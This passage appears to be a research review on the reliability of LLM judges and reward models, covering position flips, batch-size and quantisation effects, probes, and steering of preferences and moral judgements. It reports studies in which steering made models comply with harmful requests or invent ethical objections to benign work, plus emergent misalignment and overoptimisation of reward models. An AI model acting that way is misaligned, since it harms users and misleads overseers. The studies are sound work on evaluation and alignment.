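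The predictor's AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks left out of its training and 0.87 on new questions from the six benchmarks it was trained on. Leaving out other benchmarks instead gave AUCs between 0.80 and 0.83. A more flexible model with many more features reached 0.90 on the familiar benchmarks but only 0.75 on the unseen ones. GPT-4o-mini, which was given only the text of the answer and had no training for the task, reached 0.62.

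This comparison favours the activation-based predictor, because it was the only one that learned from examples. The unseen benchmarks also contained the same seven cues as the training data. A predictor that only recognised the cue would do fairly well, because the reviewers' disapproval lowers the mark by 1.56 points and an irritable tone lowers it by almost nothing. Recognising that some cue is present is easy, with an AUC of 0.97. A baseline given only the type of cue would show how much the activations add, and a test on a new kind of cue would show whether the predictor has learned something more general. The method also predicts a fall in the mark for a single answer, which is a different task from predicting position flips.

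### When a probe agrees with people and the verdict doesn't

While Xu and colleagues looked for traces of misleading cues, Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for traces of the right answer in judges that had given the wrong one. They used LLMBar, a benchmark that includes adversarial pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. Fifty judges compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. The verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time on these pairs, while the same judges had a median agreement of 89 per cent on easy pairs.

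The researchers then trained a probe on each judge's residual stream, without changing the judge. The probes matched the human labels 84.6 per cent of the time, but this alone proves little because always choosing the shorter answer would have matched 79.9 per cent. So the researchers measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and removed from the activations everything that a linear function of these features could predict. New probes trained on what was left still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent with randomly shuffled labels.

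This is evidence that the activations contain information about which answer people prefer, beyond the nine features. But the probe, unlike the judge, was trained on LLMBar's human labels. The worse answer in LLMBar is deliberately designed to look more attractive, so a probe can score well by detecting any remaining sign of attractiveness, such as a confident tone, and choosing the other answer. The poor transfer between benchmarks fits this explanation. A probe trained on LLMBar failed on RewardBench 2, and one trained on several datasets gained only about 3 points on a new dataset.

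The advantage was also mostly confined to benchmarks where surface features such as length point towards or away from the right answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone predicted the human label 80 per cent of the time on LLMBar and 96 per cent on RewardBench 2. On these two benchmarks, a simpler version of the probe, which combines one verdict estimate from each layer, beat the averaged verdict by 30 and 16 points respectively. On the four benchmarks where length was least informative, the difference was between −2 and +1 points. Across all eight benchmarks, the more accurately length alone predicted the label, the more the probe tended to improve on the raw verdict (rank correlation 0.90).

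They predicted that reading the activations wouldn't help when a judge marks one answer at a time, because there is no second answer to compare it with in length or position. Results on two sets of human-marked answers in Indian languages matched this prediction. But the human marks had almost no correlation with either the judges' marks (−0.006 and 0.013) or the probes' (0.017 and −0.053). The activations may have contained no usable information about quality, so these results only weakly support their explanation.

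### Where in the network the verdict forms

Information that can be decoded from a judge's activations may not affect its verdict, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also patched activations in 41 judges. They ran each judge on a pair of answers, then on the same pair in the opposite order. At one layer of the first run, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the second run and checked whether the verdict changed.

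Replacing the last token's activation at an early layer usually has no effect. That activation doesn't yet contain much information about the answers, and the later layers can still get the original order from all the other tokens. Once the activation reflects the choice between "A" and "B", replacing it can change the letter. The researchers tried ten depths and recorded the first at which most verdicts flipped. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network, or about layer 19 of 32.

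They compared this with the depth at which the verdict becomes readable. They applied the judge's final normalisation and output vectors to the activation at each layer, as if the network ended there. The result first matched the actual verdict at a median depth of 0.91, or about layer 29. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch worked at an earlier layer than this readout did. The middle layers therefore seem to hold the choice in a form that later layers can use but that can't yet be read with the output vectors.

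The patching depth is only approximate, because the researchers patched just 8 to 12 pairs per judge. Patching replaces the entire activation, so it shows where the choice of letter becomes fixed but not how small a change would have reversed it. It also can't work on a judge that always chooses the first answer, because both runs give the same letter.

Researchers used other edits to identify parts of the network that contribute to particular biases. An *attention head* is a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off a small set of heads in each judge reduced its preference for answers in a particular position by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the preference by 51 per cent on others. The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream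 for length bias and removed the activation's component along it. The measured bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with the human labels didn't improve.

The influential components were hard to find without switching them off. Ranking components by their direct contribution to the verdict had a correlation of only 0.31 with ranking them by the effect of switching them off. About 82 per cent of the biased effect passed through other components before reaching the verdict. Nadaf's results for reward models were consistent with this, but covered only a few pairs.

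### One evaluation, several output formats

A judge's verdict may also change when only the requested answer format changes. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5. When asked instead whether the descriptions were similar, it answered "No".

The researchers explain such cases by distinguishing the parts of the model that evaluate from the parts that turn the evaluation into a particular kind of output. They traced which components, and which connections between them, made the difference between good and bad ratings, and did the same for yes-or-no answers. They call the part common to both tasks the *latent evaluator* and the rest *task formatters*. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B, three were common to both tasks, nine were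 specific to ratings and five were specific to yes-or-no answers.

To test whether the shared components affect judging in particular, the researchers set their outputs to zero. Ratings collapsed in all the tasks they tested. In four of the five models, with one exception, scores on knowledge tests fell less than when the researchers zeroed a random set of components of the same size. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge still fell from 78 to 48 per cent (zeroing random sets lowered it to about 20 per cent), so the shared components are not used only for judging.

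To test the theory most directly, the researchers recorded the shared components' activations during a prompt that called for a top rating, then inserted them while the model processed a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce "No". If the rating and yes-or-no formats draw on the same evaluation, the answer should become "Yes". The table shows the percentage of answers that changed this way on three of the five tasks.

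| Model | Sentence similarity | Restaurant and business reviews | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B fits the theory very well, but the other models mostly don't. Several of the figures are based on 26 pairs or fewer, including those for RewardBench in Llama and both Gemma models. The researchers attribute the failures to formatters that don't respond to a pattern from another format, but they acknowledge that the shared components' pattern may also depend on the format. Steering along a single direction still changed the output in cases where inserting the whole pattern did not, which supports their explanation.

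In one of these steering experiments, researchers changed the output of a single attention head in Gemma-3-12B as it rated a pair of sentences. They measured the change against the natural difference between a similar and a dissimilar pair. A change of between half and all of that difference raised the rating from 3 to 4. This is only one example, but the change was no larger than what ordinary text produces.

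### Did the judge use the information?

Xu and colleagues show that their cues are decodable and that the directions they found can change marks. They don't claim that the judge normally lowers its marks along these directions. Subtracting a vector from answers that have lost marks doesn't settle whether it does, because if the subtraction raises marks in general, it would also help answers that had lost marks for some other reason. One could test for this by subtracting the vector from answers that are actually bad. If their marks rose just as much, the subtraction would be raising marks in general rather than undoing the cue.

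Experiments that switch off part of the network during an ordinary run come closer to showing what the judge uses. When Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the position heads, they removed something the judge itself had computed, and the bias shrank. This suggests that the judge had relied on these heads, although switching them off may also disturb other computations. The zeroing experiments in *Judge Circuits* provide similar evidence that judging depends on the shared components. They don't show that these components supply the same evaluation to every format, a claim with strong support only in Qwen2.5-7B.

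Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only that the probes can decode human preferences from inside the judges. Their patching results don't show that the judges used this information, because how early a patch could flip a judge's verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much the probe improved on that verdict. On LLMBar, the verdicts were wrong more often than right, so if the judges did use the information there, something else outweighed it.

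## Can a flip be foreseen?

Finding out whether a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers normally takes two runs, one in each order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested whether the first run alone could predict whether the verdict would flip. It used 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a wrong one. Four small judges compared the answers, each writing brief reasoning, a confidence from 0 to 100 and then a one-token verdict. Swapping the order flipped between 31.5 and 50.4 per cent of the verdicts.

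The researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream activation just before the first verdict, and used the second run only to label whether the verdict had flipped. They tested each probe on questions it had not been trained on and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random pair that flips above a random pair that doesn't.

| Judge | Pairs that flipped (%) | AUROC of probe | AUROC of logit margin | AUROC of probe on MT-Bench |
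|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4 | 0.640 | 0.577 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5 | 0.762 | 0.657 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3 | 0.850 | 0.743 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 0.621 | 0.518 | 0.734 |

The probe did better than the logit margin for every judge. It also did better, by 0.062 to 0.113, than a predictor that combined the margin with the judge's stated confidence, the answer lengths and the judge's choice.

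Some of the probe's success could come from detecting which answer the judge was about to choose. If a judge tends to favour the first answer, its verdicts for the first answer will flip more often. The researchers also compared only pairs in which the judge had made the same choice. Qwen3-8B's AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.785, while the other models' AUROCs fell by less than 0.02. So the activations contain information about the risk of a flip beyond the judge's choice, although this doesn't show that the judge uses that information.

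The last column shows how the probes did, without retraining, on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. They still ranked the pairs well, but their probabilities were less reliable. Shaik and colleagues measured the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a flip, 0 otherwise). Qwen3-1.7B's probe scored 0.234 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the 0.235 it would have scored by giving every pair the true average risk of 37.9 per cent. Qwen3-8B's probe did clearly better than the equivalent baseline, scoring 0.110 against 0.143.

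### Do only near-ties flip?

If only near-ties flipped, a small logit margin should have been a good warning sign. For Llama-3.1-8B it was hardly better than chance. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let q be the part of the margin that comes from the answers themselves and p the part that comes from their order. The margin in favour of answer A is then

q + p when A comes first, and q − p when B comes first

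The verdict flips when p is larger than q in absolute value. With q = 0.5 and p = 3, the margins are 3.5 and −2.5, so the judge strongly prefers A in one order and B in the other. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the margins are 0.6 and 0.4, so the judge prefers A in both orders even though both margins are small.

If p were the same positive number for every pair, the first margin would still identify the flips, which would be exactly the pairs with a margin between 0 and 2p. The weak results suggest that the effect of order varies from pair to pair. However, these judges wrote their reasoning before the verdict. After a judge has written an argument for one answer, the margin may be large even if the comparison was close at the start. The experiment therefore shows that flips aren't confined to small margins at the verdict, but it doesn't test a judge that answers immediately.

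Random variation between runs doesn't explain the flips. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. No changes in 100 pairs is still compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 3 per cent. The repeat run used the same settings as the first, including bfloat16 on NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processors, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different batch size.

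Position flips are also common in other judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers containing advertising and found that an average of 31.4 per cent of judgements were inconsistent after the answers swapped positions. Even the most stable judge was inconsistent in 24.4 per cent of cases.

### Rounding and batch size

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) directly measured the effect of batch size on judges. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated the harmfulness of social-media comments and marked students' short answers, with 25 items in each prompt. In bfloat16 on an RTX 5090, processing the prompts one at a time instead of several at once changed 0.5 to 2.1 per cent of the decisions.

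The paper's larger figure, 11 to 22 per cent, is for a different kind of batching, which changes the input itself by varying which items share a prompt and in what order. The rounding figure may also be higher than it would be for separate prompts, because the model wrote 25 verdicts in a row and an early change could influence the later ones.

No one seems to have measured how often batch size reverses a reward model's preference. The other measurements for which the number format is known come from general tasks. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) found that changing the batch size from 1 to 8 in bfloat16 altered five or six of Qwen3-4B's 225 multiple-choice answers, depending on the method. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that batch size rarely changed the class that text classifiers predicted, but it did change their scores, especially in larger models. A reward model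 might likewise keep its ranking while its scores change.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested next-token predictions by Qwen2.5-0.5B on an NVIDIA L4. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 320 of 32,640 predictions in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. In another float16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, but only 4.4 per cent of predictions with gaps that small changed.

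Their results also show that a test can easily miss the problem. In bfloat16, with texts of 384 tokens, running eight at once changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the steps. With 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed any gap, probably because the software adds the numbers in the same order at that length. A user who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batch size had no effect.

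### Repeating a verdict on a hosted model

Verdicts can change more often when the judge runs on a company's servers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four Gemini and Claude judges ten times on the same items at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the output repeatable. Between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of verdicts flipped between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips were concentrated on a minority of items, where the flip rate was about 40 per cent.

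In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test on the same day. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 per cent of the prompts. When the judge gave only a verdict, without reasoning, between 2.0 and 7.0 per cent of outcomes changed. This fits Khatri's finding that small numerical differences matter much more once the generated texts diverge. But the judge also declared more ties when it gave no reasoning, which may have contributed to the difference.

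Close comparisons changed most often. An identical rerun changed 43.4 per cent of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5 per cent of those with the two largest margins. Neither Ayyagari nor Yorke can attribute the changes to rounding, because the companies control the hardware, number format and batch size.

### Quantisation

Shewale compared 4-bit quantised models with their bfloat16 versions. Quantisation changed up to 12.3 per cent of the reward models' verdicts and 4.8 to 37.6 per cent of the three LLM judges' verdicts. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-3B in the simplest 4-bit format. Shewale averaged each judge's margin over both orders of the answers, so position flips don't explain the judges' changes.

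In the reward models, these flips were much easier to predict than position flips. Ranking the pairs by the size of their original margin gave an AUROC of 0.927. The reason is that quantisation usually changes the margin only a little compared with the differences between most answers. If the changes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and an average of zero, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

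where m is the original margin and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A margin equal to σ has a 16 per cent risk of flipping, while one of 2σ has a risk of only 2.3 per cent. In every reward model and 4-bit format tested, at least 88.9 per cent of the flips had a margin below 2σ.

Small reward models are more vulnerable because more of their margins fall in that range. In one 4-bit format, the margin fell in that range in 24.9 per cent of comparisons for a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0 per cent for one with 8 billion.

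The formula is less useful for predicting the total number of flips. It overestimated the rate for all the reward models and underestimated it for one judge, predicting 23.6 per cent when the actual rate was 37.6. On RewardBench, running both versions on a few hundred pairs and counting the flips is more accurate. With 200 pairs, the counted rate differed from the rate on the remaining pairs by 0.99 points on average, while the formula was off by 2.35 points.

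A flip may also matter less than it seems. Shewale had reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Excluding ties for first place, the 4-bit and original versions of the models chose different solutions for 14.6 to 65.7 per cent of the problems. But many solutions reached the same answer, so the final answers differed for only 2.6 to 9.6 per cent.

### Estimating whether the verdict is right

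A verdict can be predictably stable and still be wrong. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the first verdict was correct for 60 to 69 per cent of the pairs that didn't flip, and for 47 to 51 per cent of those that did.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes on the last token's activation to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct. They trained the probes by minimising the Brier score, with human preferences or known correct answers as labels. They wanted the estimates to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70 per cent of verdicts given a probability of 0.7 should be correct.

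For tasks with a correct answer, the average gap between the probes' estimated probability and the judges' actual accuracy was 0.018 to 0.119, depending on the judge, on new questions from the type of data used in training. When the judges stated their own confidence, the gap was 0.074 to 0.213. The probes were also better calibrated on JudgeBench, but worse on RewardBench, where the judges were usually right and the probes were too cautious. The probes needed one run of the judge, while the methods based on agreement between repeated answers used ten.

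Well-calibrated probabilities may not show which verdicts are wrong. If a judge is right 60 per cent of the time, giving every verdict a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which ones to check. On JudgeBench, the probes' AUROC for separating correct from incorrect verdicts ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. They had the best result for five of seven judges, but were barely better than chance for the weakest judge.

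### What to do with a predicted flip

The most direct response is to judge the risky pairs again in the other order. Shaik and colleagues didn't test how much work this would save, but their figures allow a rough estimate if the probe's scores for flipping and non-flipping pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Catching 80 per cent of the flips would then mean rerunning about 47 per cent of the pairs for Qwen3-8B and about 72 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 80 per cent if the pairs were chosen at random. With a probe as inaccurate as the one for Llama-3.1-8B, running every pair in both orders is probably simpler. Users of closed models have to do this anyway to detect flips, because they can't read the activations.

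If the two verdicts disagree, the user can record a tie or abstain. Abstaining avoids an arbitrary choice, but it removes many of the hardest comparisons, so the judge's accuracy will be higher on the rest than on the whole set. The user should therefore report the abstention rate with the accuracy.

The user can also give the judge more evidence or ask a person. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that an uncertain judge search the web and try again, then pass the case to a human reviewer if it is still uncertain. This is less likely to settle questions of taste. Radharapu and colleagues point out that people may disagree in such cases, so one reviewer's choice may be no more reliable than the judge's.

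A predicted quantisation flip needs a different check, which is recomputing the score at the original precision. Shewale used a small 4-bit reward model to choose among 32 solutions and recomputed the scores of those closest to the leading solution, about a quarter of all comparisons. This recovered 80 per cent of the accuracy lost to quantisation.

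## Do a language model's own moral judgements and preferences shift as easily?

People also ask chat models directly what is right, or which of two things is better. Most moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so researchers test whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, and whether its answer changes when they ask the question in another way.

### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes and pooled the replies.

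They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Each utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it should do so 92 per cent of the time.

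Such a formula can fit well only if a model rarely makes circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

Some pairs still showed position flips. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. As evidence, they show that utilities predict new choices better after averaging over both orders. But averaging would also help if position outweighed a weak preference. A model that always chooses "A" is scored as having a 50 per cent preference in both cases, so we can't tell from the averaged data whether it is indifferent or has a preference too weak to overcome the effect of position.

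The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings of the question, typing errors and different labels for the options. But each utility summarises many choices, so a model could still reverse its preference between outcomes with similar utilities even when the correlation over all outcomes is high.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's μ and σ from the model's activations on that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. The activations therefore contain some information about the later choice before the model is given an alternative or a letter to choose. However, a probe might partly detect what kind of event an outcome is, rather than how the model rates it.

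### Steering a choice between two tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied the same method to choices that had a consequence, where the model chose which of two tasks to carry out. They fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks and trained a linear probe to predict them from the activation at the end of each task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, meant to capture only what a task is about, did worse in both cases.

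The researchers then used the probe's weight vector for steering. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. When the vector was scaled to 6 per cent of the average activation norm, the model chose the task whose tokens had the vector added about 99 per cent of the time. Reversing the signs reduced this task's share to about 1 per cent. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other benign, and a random direction of the same length had no effect. The figures pool both orders of the tasks, so the steering must have overcome any effect of position.

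They report several other effects in Gemma:

| Where they added the vector | Size (share of norm) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| To one task and against the other, under six personas | −6% to +6% | Favoured task chosen in 5% to 95% of cases |
| To all tokens, with harmful requests | +5% | Compliance rose from 0% to 65% |
| To all tokens, with benign requests | −5% | Compliance fell from 100% to 70% |
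| To a harmless detail in a long business request | −5% | Model raised an invented ethical concern in 49% of cases |

As a control for the last result, the researchers steered a passage of similar length elsewhere in the request, and the rate of invented concerns fell to 2 per cent. So the effect depended on which part of the text the vector marked as bad, not just on the presence of an unusual vector.

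Steering did not work in every setting. An earlier report from the same project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found only a weak effect in the same Gemma model. The vector produced no comparable change in Qwen's choices with any method the researchers tried, even though the probe's predictions were more accurate for that model. Evidently, a direction can predict a preference very well without letting researchers control it.

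### Was 6 per cent small?

A change of 6 per cent is small in that it turns an activation of average length by at most 3.4 degrees and is far below the 37 to 47 per cent at which the output changed fastest in GPT-2's early layers. It is about six times as large as the bfloat16 rounding noise that Khatri measured in other models.

However, the researchers changed every token of both tasks. If the tasks had 100 tokens in total, the norm of the combined change would be 60 per cent of a typical activation's norm. The 6 per cent figure also understates the change if a few very large entries dominate the activation's norm.

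When Gilg and colleagues steered all tokens at layer 25, at most 4 per cent of replies were incoherent at strengths up to 5 per cent of the norm. This rose to 11 per cent of replies at a strength of 7 per cent, and 97 per cent of replies at a strength of 10 per cent. The setup differed from the one for choices, but the results suggest that the edits that controlled choices were more than half as strong as an edit that makes nearly all replies incoherent. The researchers chose the range up to 6 per cent after looking at the results, so it isn't an estimate of the smallest change that reverses a choice.

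### Moral judgement or general approval?

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested whether such directions are specific to morality. It measured the gap between a model's evaluations of two versions of a text, using moral texts, texts about other norms and purely descriptive texts. Adding one step of a "stance direction" three quarters of the way through the network raised the evaluation of both versions, typically by 70 to 150 per cent of the gap. This happened for all three kinds of text in all 14 models.

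At 100 per cent, the worse version receives the evaluation the better one had before. That could easily change the model's answer when it has to say whether an act is acceptable. But the better version rises too, so the order of the two may stay the same. A large shift in moral ratings therefore doesn't show that the model's preferences have changed.

A second direction in the same experiment represented whether something is a moral matter. One step along it lowered evaluations by 5 to 51 per cent of the gap, and the drop was not consistently larger for moral pairs. This direction is a stricter control than a random one because it has a clear effect of its own, making the model more likely to call something a moral matter. It still had less effect on evaluations than the stance direction usually did.

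*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes one dominant direction that represents both whether something is good and whether a factual claim is true. Moving activations along this direction changed the model's evaluation and also the reasons it gave, which then supported the new evaluation even at the expense of factual accuracy. The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen.

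These results suggest that steering a moral judgement often changes the model's general tendency to approve or agree. The title of *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) suggests a related problem. If vectors for rival ethical theories can replace each other, a change in the model's verdicts doesn't show that it has switched theories.

### Emotions and personas

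According to Gilg and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic identified 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing activations across stories written to express different emotions. The researchers also showed that steering along these directions changes what the model writes.

Adding emotion to a question can change a model's moral judgement without any direct edit to its activations. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions such as pride or fear to moral situations, which seven models rated for acceptability from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, enough to reverse up to 20 per cent of yes-or-no judgements. Larger models' judgements shifted less. Some of these reversals may be reasonable, since a person's fear or pride can be relevant to whether an act was acceptable.

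Work on personas began with *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traced this to internal features for misaligned characters. One feature, for a "toxic persona", was particularly effective at steering models towards or away from misalignment.

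Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used SAEs to find similar features in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models produce misaligned behaviour at rates of up to 62 per cent, and brought the rates in misaligned models back close to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with matched random directions, which suggests that the fine-tuning uses something the model already represents.

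These rates measure how often a model behaves harmfully, which doesn't show whether its evaluations have reversed. A model playing a villain may recommend an act and still call it wrong. Gilg and colleagues came closer to testing the evaluation itself. They instructed Gemma to adopt an evil persona and recorded their probe's scores as the model processed completed harmful and benign tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones with no persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the model's answer. The gap shrank without reversing in Qwen, and in both models when the activations were read at the end of the user's request.

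The instructions changed the input, and arguably the question too, because the model was now answering as someone else. So this isn't strictly a flip, but it shows that a preference measured under one persona may not hold under another.

### Rewording a moral question

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model then rewrote the stories without changing the conflict.

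Minor edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. This is hardly more than random variation, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of the original stories when asked three times. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that all preserved the conflict. However, the researchers also adapted the instructions to each way of telling the story, which may account for some of the changed verdicts.

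The format of the question mattered even more. Two structured versions of the prompt differed in details such as whether the explanation or the verdict came first. In a sample of 1,200 stories, they produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. Only 35.7 per cent of verdicts stayed the same across three versions, one of which asked for no verdict, so another model had to sort the free-form advice into one of the five categories. Two people doing the same sorting agreed on only 66.1 per cent of cases, so part of the instability comes from the labelling. The sample contained equal numbers of each of the four fault verdicts, and the "no one at fault" cases are the most likely to change, so the agreement rate could be higher on an ordinary mix of stories.

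*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses a harder test of consistency, which reverses the wording but keeps the issue the same. It presents models with "The hospital should override the refusal" and the same sentence with "should not". A model that accepts the first should reject the second, but many models changed their stance on the act when the wording changed. A general tendency to agree, like the one steering seems to affect, would produce this inconsistency if it were strong enough to make a model accept both statements.

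*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgements also shift with wording and with the order of the scenarios, and that it is not yet settled whether language models are more susceptible than people.

### Did the model have a preference to begin with?

When an edit reverses a model's choice, it may have changed a stable preference. Or the model may have had no preference, and the format of the question may have produced the answer. We can't tell which from the reversal alone, but we can from some of the other results.

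If the format produced the answers, utilities fitted to some choices shouldn't predict other choices, and activations from a task read on its own shouldn't predict them either. Both do, at least in larger models. The preference vector also affected open-ended replies and the model's ratings of its own willingness, so its effect wasn't tied to a choice between two letters. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma had some stable preferences between tasks before the edit. (The ratings ran from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10, so the strongest edits disrupted more than a preference.)

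The evidence is weaker for moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in cases where a model also gave different verdicts on repeated runs, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models. The models seem to have a firm verdict on some conflicts and little or none on others, a difference that a single rate of change for all cases doesn't show.

Consistency doesn't prove that a model has a stable moral view. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on its own moral arguments until its verdicts stayed largely the same when the order changed. On a separate test, the model still sided with whoever told the story in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training, and it accepted the user's framing more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2). Four well-chosen examples in the prompt made the untrained model about as consistent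 as the trained one, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases. Even arbitrary examples made it more consistent, so a model can learn to commit to an answer without forming a better-founded judgement.

In steering experiments, researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by refitting all the utilities while the vector is active. If adding the vector to one task changes a real preference, that task should rise in the ranking by a similar amount in every wording and order, and the choices should still contain few circles. If the format determines the answers, the rise should vary between formats.

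## Does the sensitivity matter once something is optimised against the evaluator?

An evaluator that gets a few per cent of comparisons wrong can still be good enough for ranking models on a benchmark, because many of the errors cancel out. The errors stop cancelling out when the evaluator is used to pick the best of many candidate answers, or when a chatbot is trained to score higher, because both favour the answers it rates highest, including ones it overrates.

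### Selecting for quality also selects for error

Suppose that an evaluator's score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error:

S = Q + E

Suppose an evaluator's score is an answer's quality plus an error. The error is everything that moves the score without affecting quality, such as a reward model's response to a stock phrase. If the error is zero on average and unrelated to quality, the score of a randomly chosen answer is right on average. But the highest-scoring of 100 answers usually has a positive error, because a large positive error helps an answer come first, just as high quality does.

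If Q and E both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. With equal variances, half of the winner's expected excess score is error. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 100 answers has an expected score of 3.55, made up of 1.77 points of quality and 1.77 of error (after rounding). Someone who could see quality directly would pick an answer with an expected quality of 2.51.

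A smaller error accounts for a smaller share of the winner's excess score. If the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, that share is a fifth.

In this example, adding candidates always improves the winner, although its quality rises by less than its score. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can never make quality fall as the score rises. Rare but large errors can make it fall. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one answer in 1,000, giving it a score of 9 when its quality is −1. The chance of including such an answer is only 1 per cent with ten candidates but 63 per cent with a thousand, and the bad answer almost always wins when it is included.

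| Number of answers | Expected top score | Expected quality of winner | Expected quality of winner with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −1.00 |

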